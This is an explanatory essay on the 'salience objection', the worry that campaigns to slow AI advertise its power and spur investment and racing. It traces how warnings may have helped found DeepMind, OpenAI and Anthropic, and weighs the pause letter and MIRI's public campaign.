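# The salience objection: does campaigning to slow AI fuel attention and racing?

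## What the objection says and where it was raised

The salience objection holds that campaigning to slow the development of advanced artificial intelligence speeds it up. Warning people how dangerous AI might become also means telling them how powerful it might become, and some of them will then want to build it, fund it, or get there before a rival does. Most of the people who have raised the objection share the campaigners' fears about AI but disagree with them about publicity.

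Suppose a campaigner meets the finance minister of a medium-sized country, who thinks of AI as a fancy autocomplete. The campaigner explains that several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Superintelligence, which would be far more capable, might follow, and nobody knows how to control it. The campaigner hopes the minister will want a treaty, but the minister leaves wanting a national AGI programme.

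"Salience objection" is a descriptive label. The writers who raised the worry mostly spoke of attention hazards, or of making AI's power salient.

### Three premises

For the objection to succeed as a reason not to campaign, three things have to be true:

1. The campaign makes people take AGI seriously who otherwise would not have done so yet.
2. Enough of them respond by building AI, funding it or racing (developing it faster, or with less care, because a rival might get there first).
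3. The resulting speed-up exceeds the slowdown that the campaign wins.

Each premise is a claim about the campaign's counterfactual effect, the difference between what happens with the campaign and what would have happened without it. The word "yet" in the first premise therefore matters. If an investor hears about AGI from a campaigner in March and would have heard about it from a newspaper in September, the campaign is responsible for only six months of that investor's money.

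The second premise doesn't require many people. A slowdown usually needs broad agreement among legislators, several companies and probably more than one government, whereas a speed-up may need only a handful of people with talent and capital. If ninety-nine companies decide the next step is too risky, the hundredth can still take it. So a campaign could in principle persuade nearly everybody who hears it and still fail because of someone it didn't persuade. But that person has to be able to change the pace of the field, and most people who get excited about AI after reading an opinion piece can't.

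The third premise is easy to overlook, but the objection depends on it. A campaign might prompt a new competitor, whose presence brings AGI forward by six months, and also win a rule that holds everyone back for a year. The first two premises would then be true, but the campaign would still have been worth running, at least by its own standards. Someone who accepts only those two premises has found a drawback of campaigning, but not yet a reason to stop.

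### Attention hazards

The general idea comes from *Information Hazards* (2011), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone to cause it. The hazard can lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a bare idea, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb, if a competent team can work out the details for itself. An attention hazard is the extra risk that comes from drawing attention to potent data or ideas, even those already published.

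A person who wants to do harm can't investigate every way of doing it, so anything that narrows the search helps them. In Bostrom's example, if a country's experts constantly discuss how to protect it from viral attack, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. This could happen even if every fact in the discussion had been public for years.

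Bostrom calls it a mistake to assume that further discussion of a public idea can do no further harm, because how often people discuss an idea is a clue to how promising it is. His point answers one quick reply to the salience objection, that everyone has already heard of killer robots.

The analogy with AI is imperfect, though. Bostrom's adversary wants destruction, so a warning also serves as a recommendation. The founder of an AI company presumably does not want to die. A warning might still attract a founder who believes the part about power but dismisses the part about danger. It might also attract one who believes both parts and concludes that the founder's own group is careful and should therefore build the technology first. A warning ought to deter people if they accept all of it and it doesn't flatter them into thinking they are the careful ones.

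Bostrom sees risks in silence too, since clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire when an adversary notices the secrecy and infers that the secret is valuable. His example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright, which he calls rather dull but which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He also wonders whether studying existential risk might do more harm than good, though he says one likes to believe it does not. His paper only catalogues such hazards and doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, so it offers a mechanism for the salience objection but no evidence of how large the effect is.

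### A subject people avoided

Before December 2022, the AI safety community, the loose network of researchers, writers and funders who work on catastrophic risk from AI, had warned of the danger in books, on popular podcasts and in conversations with governments. But its members had mostly not proposed slowing AI down.

Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, found it strange that the AI safety community had dismissed slowing AI down. Her post *Let's think about slowing down AI* (22 December 2022) caricatured the community as having spent fifteen years trying to design a godlike, perfectly good AI and found it hard. In her telling, it then rejected the alternative of getting people not to build dangerous AI, because that would involve coordinating too many people. "Don't speed it up yourself" was a popular rule, but people didn't take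 actively slowing AI down seriously. Grace agreed with another writer that there had been a "quasi-taboo", but warned that she could see only her own corner of a large community.

The explanation is partly social. The blogger Scott Alexander's essay "Why Not Slow AI Progress?", published that August and released in audio on the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), begins by imagining that oil companies and environmental activists all belong to one "fossil fuel community" and go to the same parties. Alexander thought the people who feared AI and the people who built it were in roughly this position, so campaigning against AI progress meant campaigning against friends.

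Grace listed other reasons people were reluctant to try to slow AI. The phrase "slow down AI" made people think of sabotage or terrorism rather than lobbying companies to agree on when to pause. People who were grateful for technology hated sounding like Luddites. Some hoped that advanced AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives. Others felt awkward about obstructing someone else's project.

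None of the ten reasons Grace lists against slowing AI is the salience objection, the fear of drawing attention to AI. She had been talking to people about slowing AI for months and had, in her words, "an abundance of reasons" against it. She summarised three from Alexander: that slowing would lose an arms race, that worldwide coordination is extremely hard, and that agitating for it would betray friends in the AI companies. She added seven more she had heard: that delay is futile, that convincing enough people is absurdly ambitious, that we can't put off powerful AI forever, that fast progress may be safer, that particular methods of slowing have drawbacks that outweigh their benefits, that advanced AI will protect us from other catastrophes, and that regulators don't understand the technology.

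People don't always give their real reasons, and Grace was sampling her own acquaintances. Still, if worry about hype had been a main reason for the taboo, it is odd that it made no impression on her when she was collecting objections so diligently.

Grace went further and recommended publicity. Her list of eleven ways to slow AI includes telling the world that AI is becoming seriously dangerous, through demonstrations of risk, science fiction, television appearances and opinion pieces. If enough people condemned AI progress, she thought, this would eventually influence job choices, company policies and national laws. The same list includes withholding research, as the physicist Leo Szilard and colleagues did when they arranged to keep nuclear findings out of German hands in the 1940s. Grace didn't discuss the tension between Szilard's approach and a television campaign. The two need not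 conflict, since a campaigner can publicise a danger without publishing how to build anything, but the salience objection is that even a vague public warning might give away something useful.

Grace did consider one risk of public alarm, that frightened voters and ignorant regulators might demand the wrong rules. She wasn't very worried, because the aim was to slow AI down and bad regulation often slows things down, usually by accident.

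To show that people can be convinced of the danger, she pointed out that many in the AI safety community had gone on to build AI, some of them running AI companies, and that they presumably already thought it risky. That is decent evidence that the argument persuades people, but a believer in the salience objection would say it also shows that people who are persuaded may go on to build AI.

### Where the point does appear

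Readers raised the objection in their replies to Grace. One suggested that AI's danger might attract more people than it deters, because founders can use it to pitch investors. Another observed that working out which technologies are dangerous can speed up work on them. A third urged Grace to write the accessible case for AI risk that she had said she could write, but later added that people should perhaps think a bit more before anyone published it. These were brief remarks in a long discussion that focused far more on races and regulation.

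Zach Stein-Perlman, a colleague at AI Impacts whom Grace had thanked in her post, stated the objection more fully in the spring of 2023. The question was less theoretical by then, as an open letter in March had called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea asked Grace about the letter in an interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*. But when Stein-Perlman compiled a reading list on slowing AI, he found little research to include and remarked that the subject had no experts.

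His own contribution was a list of 22 considerations that bear on any attempt to slow AI. The salience objection appears in two of them. On advocacy to governments, he warned that a campaigner may end up "convincing people about AI capabilities more than risk". His reason was that the claim that AI is really powerful is easy to understand and may be a necessary step in any argument that AI is really risky. A listener who follows only half the argument will therefore understand that AI is powerful but not why it is risky.

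He also raised the objection when discussing warning signs, by which he meant events that make many people worry about AI accidents. He thought some events could make AI's power obvious without making the risk obvious. Others might alarm the companies and their researchers but not governments or the public. To the extent that a warning sign makes AI's power more salient, it could make people more excited about building AI. He still expected warning signs to be mostly good, because they would lead developers to slow down and to slow one another down. He was less sure about frightening demonstrations. He considered them acceptable in at least some cases but did not know when they worked.

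The clearest early statement of the objection is a caution in a document that broadly favours slowing AI. Stein-Perlman asserted a version of the first premise, accepted that the second might be true, and made no claim about the third. He said he was uncertain about the effects of advocacy, and he did not advise against campaigning.

### Four other objections

People often confuse the salience objection with four other complaints about slowing AI. One way to separate them is to imagine that everyone with money or power already takes AGI completely seriously. A campaign could not then alert any of them to AGI, so the salience objection would fail, but the other four could all still hold.

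One complaint is that campaigning to slow AI does slow some companies, but they are the most careful ones. Grace reports Alexander's version, which is that criticism will discourage the friendliest developers and leave the reckless ones to get there first. One of her readers described how a law might have the same effect. The public demands limits on AGI companies, and the limits bind the firms that have safety teams but miss the firms that insist they are only making useful tools.

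The worry about foreign rivals is the easiest to confuse with the salience objection, because both often involve China. The usual worry is that the United States will slow down while China continues at the same pace as before. The salience objection is that China will speed up because American campaigners have convinced its leaders that AGI is worth having. Assessing the salience objection therefore requires evidence of why a rival is moving at its current pace, while evidence of the pace itself is enough to assess the usual worry.

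Campaigning might also make enemies. Grace quotes Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who predicted that a push for regulation would fail and would lead AI researchers to see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". She answered that caution is cooperative, since many AI researchers are also afraid. The median respondent in surveys of the field put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5 to 10 percent. Byrnes was worried about resentment among people who already build AI, whereas the salience objection is about enthusiasm among people who don't build it yet.

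The last complaint usually comes from people outside the AI safety community who are concerned with discrimination, privacy or corporate power. They argue that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now. Some add that technology executives encourage such talk because it keeps investors' money coming, an argument much like Stein-Perlman's. But many of them think the talk of extinction is nonsense and would object to it even if it had no effect on the pace of AI. People who press the salience objection generally worry about the pace because they think the danger is real.

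## Did warnings about AI help to found the leading labs?

Warnings about AI may already have backfired once. In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argues that two decades of talk about the dangers of superintelligence persuaded software entrepreneurs that it was achievable and enormously powerful. Those entrepreneurs, he says, then founded the labs that the people who warned of the dangers now fear. He compares this to environmentalists who fought nuclear power and got coal plants.

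Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics, is a less sympathetic critic than Stein-Perlman, since he sees no good reason to expect AGI soon. He says that in 2013 he questioned two leaders of the rationalist movement, the online community that did the most to spread the fear of AI. He asked why they thought their awareness campaign would help, when it might inspire people to speed up the research. By his account, both already knew the argument and agreed that they might well make things worse, but neither gave him a reason to think the benefits would outweigh the harm.

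He is the only source for the story, which he published twelve years later. It also fits oddly with Grace's experience, since the ten reasons against slowing AI that she had collected by 2022 did not include this one. Perhaps people had conceded the point and then stopped thinking about it. Even if he remembers the conversations perfectly, they show that two people admitted a risk, not that the risk came true. He concedes that the 2013 argument was wrong in one respect. He and others had imagined a space race against foreign projects, but the actual competition was between American companies seeking profit.

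Warnings could have helped the labs by convincing people that AGI was possible, by bringing in money and introductions, or by supplying recruits. The distinction matters because a campaign to slow AI might spread that belief without investing in anyone.

### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They found funding through Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer at the centre of the rationalist movement and the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2006 Yudkowsky had helped the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel to start the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the potential benefits and dangers of advanced AI.

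According to Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. The philosopher Émile Torres, who made much the same case as Landau-Taylor in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024), adds that Hassabis followed Thiel back to his mansion to ask for money and got $1.85 million. *The end is nigh*, by Alton, also credits Yudkowsky with a part in the introduction. Landau-Taylor mentions only that Thiel met DeepMind's founder at an event run by Yudkowsky's institute, so if anything he understates the connection.

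Jaan Tallinn's investment is an even clearer case. Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, told the physicist Steve Hsu in an April 2026 interview that he came across Yudkowsky's essays in 2007 or 2008 and eventually sent him a cold email. According to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups*, he remained sceptical until they talked for four hours in March 2009. He then invested in DeepMind and joined its board. LCFI's *Jaan Tallinn*, a profile from a Cambridge research centre, confirms this. He invested because he was afraid, and told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care".

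So the warnings brought DeepMind money and introductions, but it is much less clear that they gave its founders the idea. Legg had contributed to a mailing list that Yudkowsky set up in 2001, but according to Salon the list's description of its topics included strategies to *accelerate* the Singularity, the moment when AI begins to redesign itself and rapidly surpasses us. Yudkowsky was spreading excitement about AGI before he was known for warning about it, so anything Legg picked up in those years can't be blamed on warnings. Hassabis came to AI through chess, video games and neuroscience. A *Book review* of Mallaby's history on the forum LessWrong quotes Mallaby's judgement that Hassabis was never one of the Singularity crowd.

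In 2010 Thiel liked DeepMind partly because backing it was so contrarian. By late 2012 he had stopped investing because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. That year AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto, set off a race to hire AI researchers, and within about two years Facebook and Google were both trying to buy DeepMind. If Hassabis had found no backer in 2010 and had had to wait for AlexNet, the company would have lost around two years, and the field as a whole presumably less. The wait could have been longer, though, because even after AlexNet Hassabis was spending half his time in California looking for money.

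### OpenAI

Landau-Taylor traces OpenAI's founding in 2015 to Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, to a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had co-founded the year before. Landau-Taylor says that Elon Musk and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter there on the importance of AI safety, and that both helped found OpenAI months later.

The timing is suggestive, but he is inferring a motive from a sequence of events. Sam Altman, who proposed the lab, seems to have had the idea before the conference. Dyos (2025), in *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder*, reports Altman's recollection that in 2014 "people were afraid to talk to me" because he was saying he wanted to start an AGI effort. The conference may have helped to bring the founders together, but it can't have given Altman a plan he was already describing the year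 before.

Altman explained his reasoning in an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, which came out in their later court case and appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world.

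This is good evidence for Landau-Taylor's argument, up to a point. Altman had clearly taken the warning seriously. That same year, according to Salon, he called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. But he responded to the warning by founding a new company because of rivalry with Google and his assumption that nobody could stop AI.

Musk was even more preoccupied with rivals. In February 2016 he told his cofounder Greg Brockman that DeepMind, by then part of Google, was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that OpenAI must hire the best people or "get whipped". The rivalry was also personal. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014 and lost to Google, and he had quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who thought it speciesist to worry about AI replacing humanity. The LessWrong *Book review* relays Mallaby's account that Musk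 hosted a DeepMind safety meeting at his company SpaceX, listened to DeepMind's plans, and then helped to found a competitor, which left Hassabis feeling double-crossed.

The warnings and rivalry are hard to separate as causes of OpenAI's founding, because someone who thought AGI was a fantasy would not have worried about Google building it first. DeepMind, the rival that frightened Musk, had got started with money from Yudkowsky's circle.

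On 3 February 2023 Altman himself credited Yudkowsky, tweeting that he had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI. He said Yudkowsky had got many of them interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind find funding when the idea was far outside respectable opinion, and was "critical in the decision to start openai". The newsletter Smoking Robot (2023) preserves the wording and presents it as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had been blaming people like Altman for humanity's coming doom. Torres agrees that Altman was partly trolling. The tweet is therefore not ideal evidence, but Altman was there when OpenAI began, and his claim about DeepMind agrees with the other accounts.

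Landau-Taylor's list includes a grant made two years after OpenAI opened. He says that in 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy directed $30 million to OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, and that Open Philanthropy's leader, Holden Karnofsky, received a board seat. In November 2015 Musk had already told Brockman to announce a $1 billion funding commitment and had promised to cover whatever others didn't provide. The grant may have helped OpenAI grow, but OpenAI would have existed without it.

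The founders' concern about AI helped them hire. OpenAI was offering less than its competitors, and Facebook was paying $800,000 a year to one researcher Brockman wanted. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers on the eve of OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that the team felt great, because DeepMind didn't have "do the right thing" on its side. Tallinn told Hsu that capable researchers understand AI could get out of hand, so a leader who admits the danger has more authority with them than one who scoffs at it. He thought the enormous sums Mark Zuckerberg had paid for AI talent were at least some evidence that leaders who scoff have to pay more to hire.

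### Anthropic and xAI

Anthropic fits Landau-Taylor's argument best. Seven OpenAI employees, including the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found it in 2021. According to people who spoke to Semafor, they left partly because they thought OpenAI wasn't focused enough on safety. Tallinn led the first big funding round, of $124 million, and Salon puts his share at $25 million. Landau-Taylor also cites $500 million from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism until his arrest for fraud. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members had concluded that this meant preventing an AI catastrophe. Many of Anthropic's early employees also came from the movement.

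Landau-Taylor thinks the movement did this for the whole industry. He says that its conferences began inviting the heads of AI labs to recruit in 2015, and that it eventually supplied a substantial fraction of the labs' top research talent. He gives no count, and some of those people would surely have gone into AI anyway.

But Anthropic's founders were already AI developers, not newcomers whom a warning had alerted to the field. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei had pushed forward the large language models that became ChatGPT. Their departure added another competitor, and Tallinn saw this problem when he invested. He thought it was great to have a lab focused on safety, but also that "this is proliferation".

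In one episode, Anthropic's existence as an extra competitor seems to have sped things up despite its own restraint. According to Mallaby, OpenAI released ChatGPT rather hastily in November 2022 because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Anthropic did have a chatbot, Claude, but Tallinn says it held Claude back over safety concerns when it could have released it much earlier.

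Even if the rumour brought ChatGPT out three months early, AGI wouldn't necessarily arrive three months early. OpenAI already had plenty of money, and its researchers would have kept working if the release had come later. GPT-4, the stronger model that followed in March 2023, would have been just as impressive if the public had never seen its predecessor, and investors may care more about what AI can do than about how long they have known about it. Politicians would also have noticed AI later, which matters if regulation can slow it down. On the other hand, ChatGPT was an unusual product, and money and talent that arrive early can attract more of both. Still, unless these effects compound strongly, the rumour seems more likely to have brought AGI forward by less than three months than by more.

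In the online discussion *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, one commenter answers "at least a little", though not that much. The commenter argues that because there are few true frontier labs, each one puts some pressure on the others to cut corners. Even a company that doesn't care about extinction has ordinary bugs to fix before a release, and it will fix fewer of them if it fears being scooped.

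Musk's next company, xAI, is weak evidence for the salience objection, although it looks like the most damning example. He signed the open letter calling for a pause in early 2023 and announced the new AI lab four months later. But he had co-founded OpenAI eight years earlier and had tried to buy DeepMind before that, so no letter in 2023 could have alerted him to AGI. He illustrates a different problem, which is that some people who accept that AI is dangerous conclude that they had better build it themselves. Musk had warned for years against leaving AI in the hands of one big corporation, but he has since merged xAI into a trillion-dollar conglomerate.

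### Would it have happened anyway?

The obvious reply to Landau-Taylor is that deep learning, the technique behind AlexNet and later AI systems, was advancing without Yudkowsky's help. Facebook and Google had the money, and by early 2016 they were paying researchers like sports stars. Someone would eventually have built powerful AI.

That is probably right, but it may understate how much a few believers mattered. Many companies wanted AI in 2014, but very few were trying to build AGI. Facebook offered more than Google for DeepMind, and Hassabis turned it down because Zuckerberg didn't see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Google's own researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, yet language models were never as central to Google's strategy as they were to OpenAI's. Altman also recalls that AGI was disreputable in 2014. He may be exaggerating,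 since founders like to remember being lonely in their beliefs. But if AGI was even half as disreputable as he says, each early convert mattered far more than a convert would today.

Torres finds it plausible that without the doomers there would have been no AGI race by 2024. That seems too strong, since AlexNet, the transformer and Google's cash had little to do with them. A delay of a year or a few years is more plausible, and it would have come mostly from DeepMind starting later and OpenAI having no such rival to chase.

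Others accept that the warnings helped to found the labs but think this was good. They argue that if AGI was coming regardless, it was better for people who worry about it to build it. This was Tallinn's reason for investing. Karnofsky, who had by then joined Anthropic, defended a version of this argument to the podcaster Rob Wiblin in July 2025. He argued that if Anthropic announced it was dropping out, its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and an easier time recruiting.

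He may well be right about 2025, but that doesn't settle whether founding Anthropic was wise in 2021, when there were fewer rivals. The defence also assumes that a careless owner would have moved just as fast, though Zuckerberg's indifference suggests otherwise. A company that sees AI as one gadget among several might take fewer precautions and still reach AGI later, because it isn't trying to build it.

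Tallinn himself told Semafor in 2023 that the strategy had failed, although he still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious of the labs. Three years later he explained to Hsu why a similar plan of Hassabis's had gone wrong. DeepMind was supposed to build up a comfortable lead, then stop and use the time to make AI safe. That could work with one careful lab far ahead of everyone else, but once OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI existed, no lab had enough of a lead to do it.

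### Build it safely, or don't build it?

Most of the people in this history were saying that AGI was coming and that someone should make it safe, which came close to inviting people to work on it. They were not campaigning to slow AI down. A campaigner who says that nobody should build AGI yet is asking for something different, which might not have the same effects.

The money would mostly disappear, because people who want to stop the labs don't usually buy shares in them. Tallinn did, but he thought at the time that he was helping to finance a safer version of the technology. Recruitment should fall too. Landau-Taylor himself reports that sending people to the labs became contentious after 2022, when leading figures in the movement began to speak publicly against the companies, although it didn't stop.

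Belief in AI's power is harder to contain because, as Stein-Perlman said, a listener may take in only the half of the message about power. This is the part of Landau-Taylor's case that applies to slowdown campaigning, and he expects the same effect on governments as on entrepreneurs. But a slowdown campaign also disputes the assumption behind Altman's proposal, that AI was going to happen anyway. If he had thought there was a decent chance of stopping it, the argument for building it before Google did would have been much weaker.

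In 2015 there was hardly any such campaign for Altman to take seriously, and he was content to let regulation wait. He and Musk had been discussing a public letter about regulation. On 24 June, Altman suggested releasing it only after the new lab was under way, with a note saying he had been thinking about what constraints the world needed. Musk replied that he agreed on all points.

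## Does a campaign still add attention after ChatGPT?

In 2015, when Altman and Musk were discussing their letter, a public warning about AGI would have introduced the idea to most of its readers. That stopped being true after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Anyone who wonders how powerful AI is can now find out by using a chatbot. So the main reply to the salience objection has become that AI products draw far more attention to AI's power than campaigners do. On this view, a campaign adds little attention, but its message about risk is still new to people.

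In her 2023 interview with Hear This Idea, Grace gave a reason to think that products matter more than warnings. She thought that labs probably encourage others to try when they announce a result, even if they keep the method secret, because it is often easier to do something once you know it can be done. An opinion piece may persuade somebody that the attempt is worth making, but it doesn't prove that the attempt can succeed, as a working product does.

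Some people came to see ChatGPT as a kind of warning. *Briefly how I've updated since ChatGPT* describes OpenAI's approach as releasing AI as early as possible, so that the world would start taking it seriously long before humans lost control. The writer had thought this approach crazy and now found it less so. This reasoning is nearly the reverse of the salience objection, because it treats early attention as a source of caution. The obvious complaint was that ChatGPT had spurred other companies to catch up, but the writer thought this would have happened whenever anyone released an equivalent AI.

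### A thousand listeners

A campaign that used to backfire might now help, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 1,000 people hear a campaign, and afterwards all of them take AGI seriously. Of those who didn't take it seriously before, 5 percent go on to build or fund AI. Of all 1,000, 2 percent go on to work for restraint, because the argument about danger is new even to people who already knew AI was powerful.

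| Listeners who already took AGI seriously | Newly persuaded | New builders and funders | New people working for restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (10 percent) | 900 | 45 | 20 |
| 900 (90 percent) | 100 | 5 | 20 |

The same speech recruits mostly for the labs in one row and mostly for the campaign in the other. It recruits as many people for the labs as for the campaign when 60 percent of the audience already takes AGI seriously.

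The campaign's effect also depends on how much each person changes the pace of AI, and a builder may change it more than an activist does. If one builder has as much effect as *w* people working for restraint, the campaign helps only when the share of listeners who already take AGI seriously is above 1 − 0.4/*w*. When that share is 90 percent, the campaign still backfires if *w* is more than 4. The share has to be above 96 percent if *w* is 10, and above 99 percent if *w* is 40.

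Hassabis surely had more effect than four activists, but most of the new "builders" in the example would buy some shares or take a job that somebody else would otherwise have filled. The rare person who could found a leading lab raises the average effect, but is among the least likely to learn about AGI from a campaigner. Engineers with the talent and backers to start an AI company have been following AI closely since ChatGPT, if not before. The people a campaign can still surprise tend to have less influence over the technology, though politicians may be an exception.

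The example also overstates how many builders the campaign adds, because when 90 percent of listeners already know about AGI, the other 100 would probably have heard about it soon anyway.

### Is the risk still news?

The result depends entirely on the example's assumption that the campaign recruits 2 percent of all its listeners for restraint, however many of them already take AGI seriously. Suppose instead that everyone who knows about AI's power has also heard about the danger and made up their mind, so that the campaign recruits only from the newly persuaded. It then produces 45 builders and 18 people working for restraint when awareness is low, and 5 builders and 2 people working for restraint when awareness is high. The ratio is 2.5 to 1 in both cases, so higher awareness makes the campaign less harmful but never beneficial.

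So everybody has to know that AI is powerful, and there has to be a large group who have not yet taken in the argument that it might kill them.

Readers of Grace's original post disagreed about whether such a group existed. One thought that policymakers and AI researchers mostly considered the risks too speculative to outweigh the gains from fast progress. Another replied that a substantial part of the public was already afraid, citing informal polls of Uber drivers and people on Twitter, which the reader admitted were a terrible sample. Both could have been right, in which case the people with the most say over AI had not yet heard the argument about risk, or at least had not accepted it.

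The 2 percent could also go up, because a warning about machines that outthink people is easier to believe after watching a machine write a decent essay. The 90 percent could be too high, since many people use a chatbot every day without ever considering AGI. They may well include the finance minister who thinks of AI as a fancy autocomplete.

Taking AGI seriously is a matter of degree. An investor who already believes AGI is possible might become more confident after hearing a hundred eminent people worry about it, as Bostrom's point about public ideas suggests. But the investor can also look at sales figures, which are better evidence.

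### The pause letter and the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked that the pause be public and verifiable. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not asking for a ban on all AI research or on products already on the market.

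The letter's central argument came from OpenAI, which had recently written that it might at some point be important for the most advanced projects to accept independent review before training new systems and to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The signatories agreed and added, "That point is now."

A would-be builder probably learned little about AI's power from this. OpenAI had released GPT-4 that same month and had already said publicly that later systems might need limits, so only the request to stop was new.

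No leading lab paused in response to the letter. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he criticised the letter and did not present this as compliance. The campaign therefore produced no six-month delay to offset any excitement it caused, and any good the letter did was indirect.

Grace signed the letter and hoped it would get attention. She told Hear This Idea that even if it failed, a lot of attention would help the next attempt at a pause. When the hosts asked which criticisms had stood out to her, she mainly mentioned the worry that a pause would erase the leading company's lead and make the race faster afterwards, and she didn't mention the worry that the letter would advertise AI. She feared that if a letter of this kind got too little attention, a pause would look hopeless.

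She also thought campaigners should ask for something close to what they want, even if it sounds wild, because small requests that everybody already finds reasonable may never change what people find reasonable. The letter's reception made her more confident that ordinary people see the danger quite easily. She had once had a lively conversation about it with a woman who was showing her make-up at Sephora. She thought people in technology often have some stake in whether the argument is right, while someone running a shop can simply ask whether they want smarter-than-human agents around and decide that they don't.

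One of the hosts wondered whether campaigners had a fixed stock of trust and might use it up by raising false alarms. At least one other sympathiser similarly worried that the outreach was succeeding too long before AI became truly dangerous. Grace answered that asking for a pause is more like placing a bet, because people who turn out to be right gain credibility. She expected to win because AI was likely to keep looking frightening. But she was imagining that a pause had happened, and none has, so the bet hasn't been tested.

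In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The chief executives of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did hundreds of AI scientists and other public figures.

The signatories warned about risk in general but did not ask anyone to slow down, so the statement was not slowdown campaigning. It can't have alerted the leading labs to AGI, because their chiefs had signed it. It may have impressed people who had never thought of comparing a chatbot to a nuclear weapon. The salience objection fits this statement better than the other text, because the statement conveys how much is at stake without a request to stop.

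### MIRI goes public

Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, responded most drastically to the events of 2023. At the start of 2024 it announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its new aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI was founded in 2000 to build such AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. It gave up that assumption within a few years and spent most of the next two decades on research and on building a community of researchers.

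Part of the reason was despair. MIRI had already judged that the research push it began in 2017 had largely failed, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. But MIRI had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than it had thought they would be. Yudkowsky's article in *TIME*, which called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. When MIRI's chief executive attended a US Senate forum, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests for their probability of doom.

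This is some evidence that the argument about risk was still new to people after ChatGPT and that they would listen to it. But it comes from an organisation describing the success of its own message, and people who agree to a meeting about extinction are not a random sample. Still, MIRI is not usually optimistic. It called the new policy work very unlikely to save humanity, though more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

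Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in a note to the announcement. She argued that research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run, and she expected more from technical arguments aimed at government scientists and lab leaders than from philosophical ones aimed at the public.

In May 2024 MIRI set out its campaign strategy, rejecting advice to be diplomatic and stay within the range of respectable opinion. It said that plenty of other groups were already doing that, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public. It also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would motivate laws as drastic as the ones it wanted.

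Neither document discusses whether the campaign might excite people about AI. The institute did decide against building demonstrations of frightening AI, the sort of publicity Stein-Perlman was unsure about, because they didn't suit its strengths and because it thought it would be too late by the time anyone could demonstrate the abilities it feared most.

The campaign was also tiny. MIRI began 2024 with a communications team of two, one of whom had done the work largely alone since 2014. ChatGPT did far more than that team to make people aware that AI is powerful.

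*First look* (Axios, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote the proposal with five others, said the delay would give society more time to prepare. Few Axios readers probably needed him to tell them that AI was important. But Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier essay, *AI 2027*, and the example of the 1,000 listeners gives him no more weight than any other listener.

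### What the money can't show

Investment in AI has grown enormously during the campaigns to slow it. Anthropic raised $124 million in its 2021 round and $30 billion, about 240 times as much, in a single round in February 2026. A believer in the salience objection might point out that the pause letter, the extinction statement and MIRI's campaign all came in the years between.

AI also became useful enough to sell in those years. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, two months before the pause letter. That spring, the computing for a language model's final training run cost roughly $40 million, while the biggest technology companies were worth around $1 trillion. These companies could afford to spend far more once they expected a profit.

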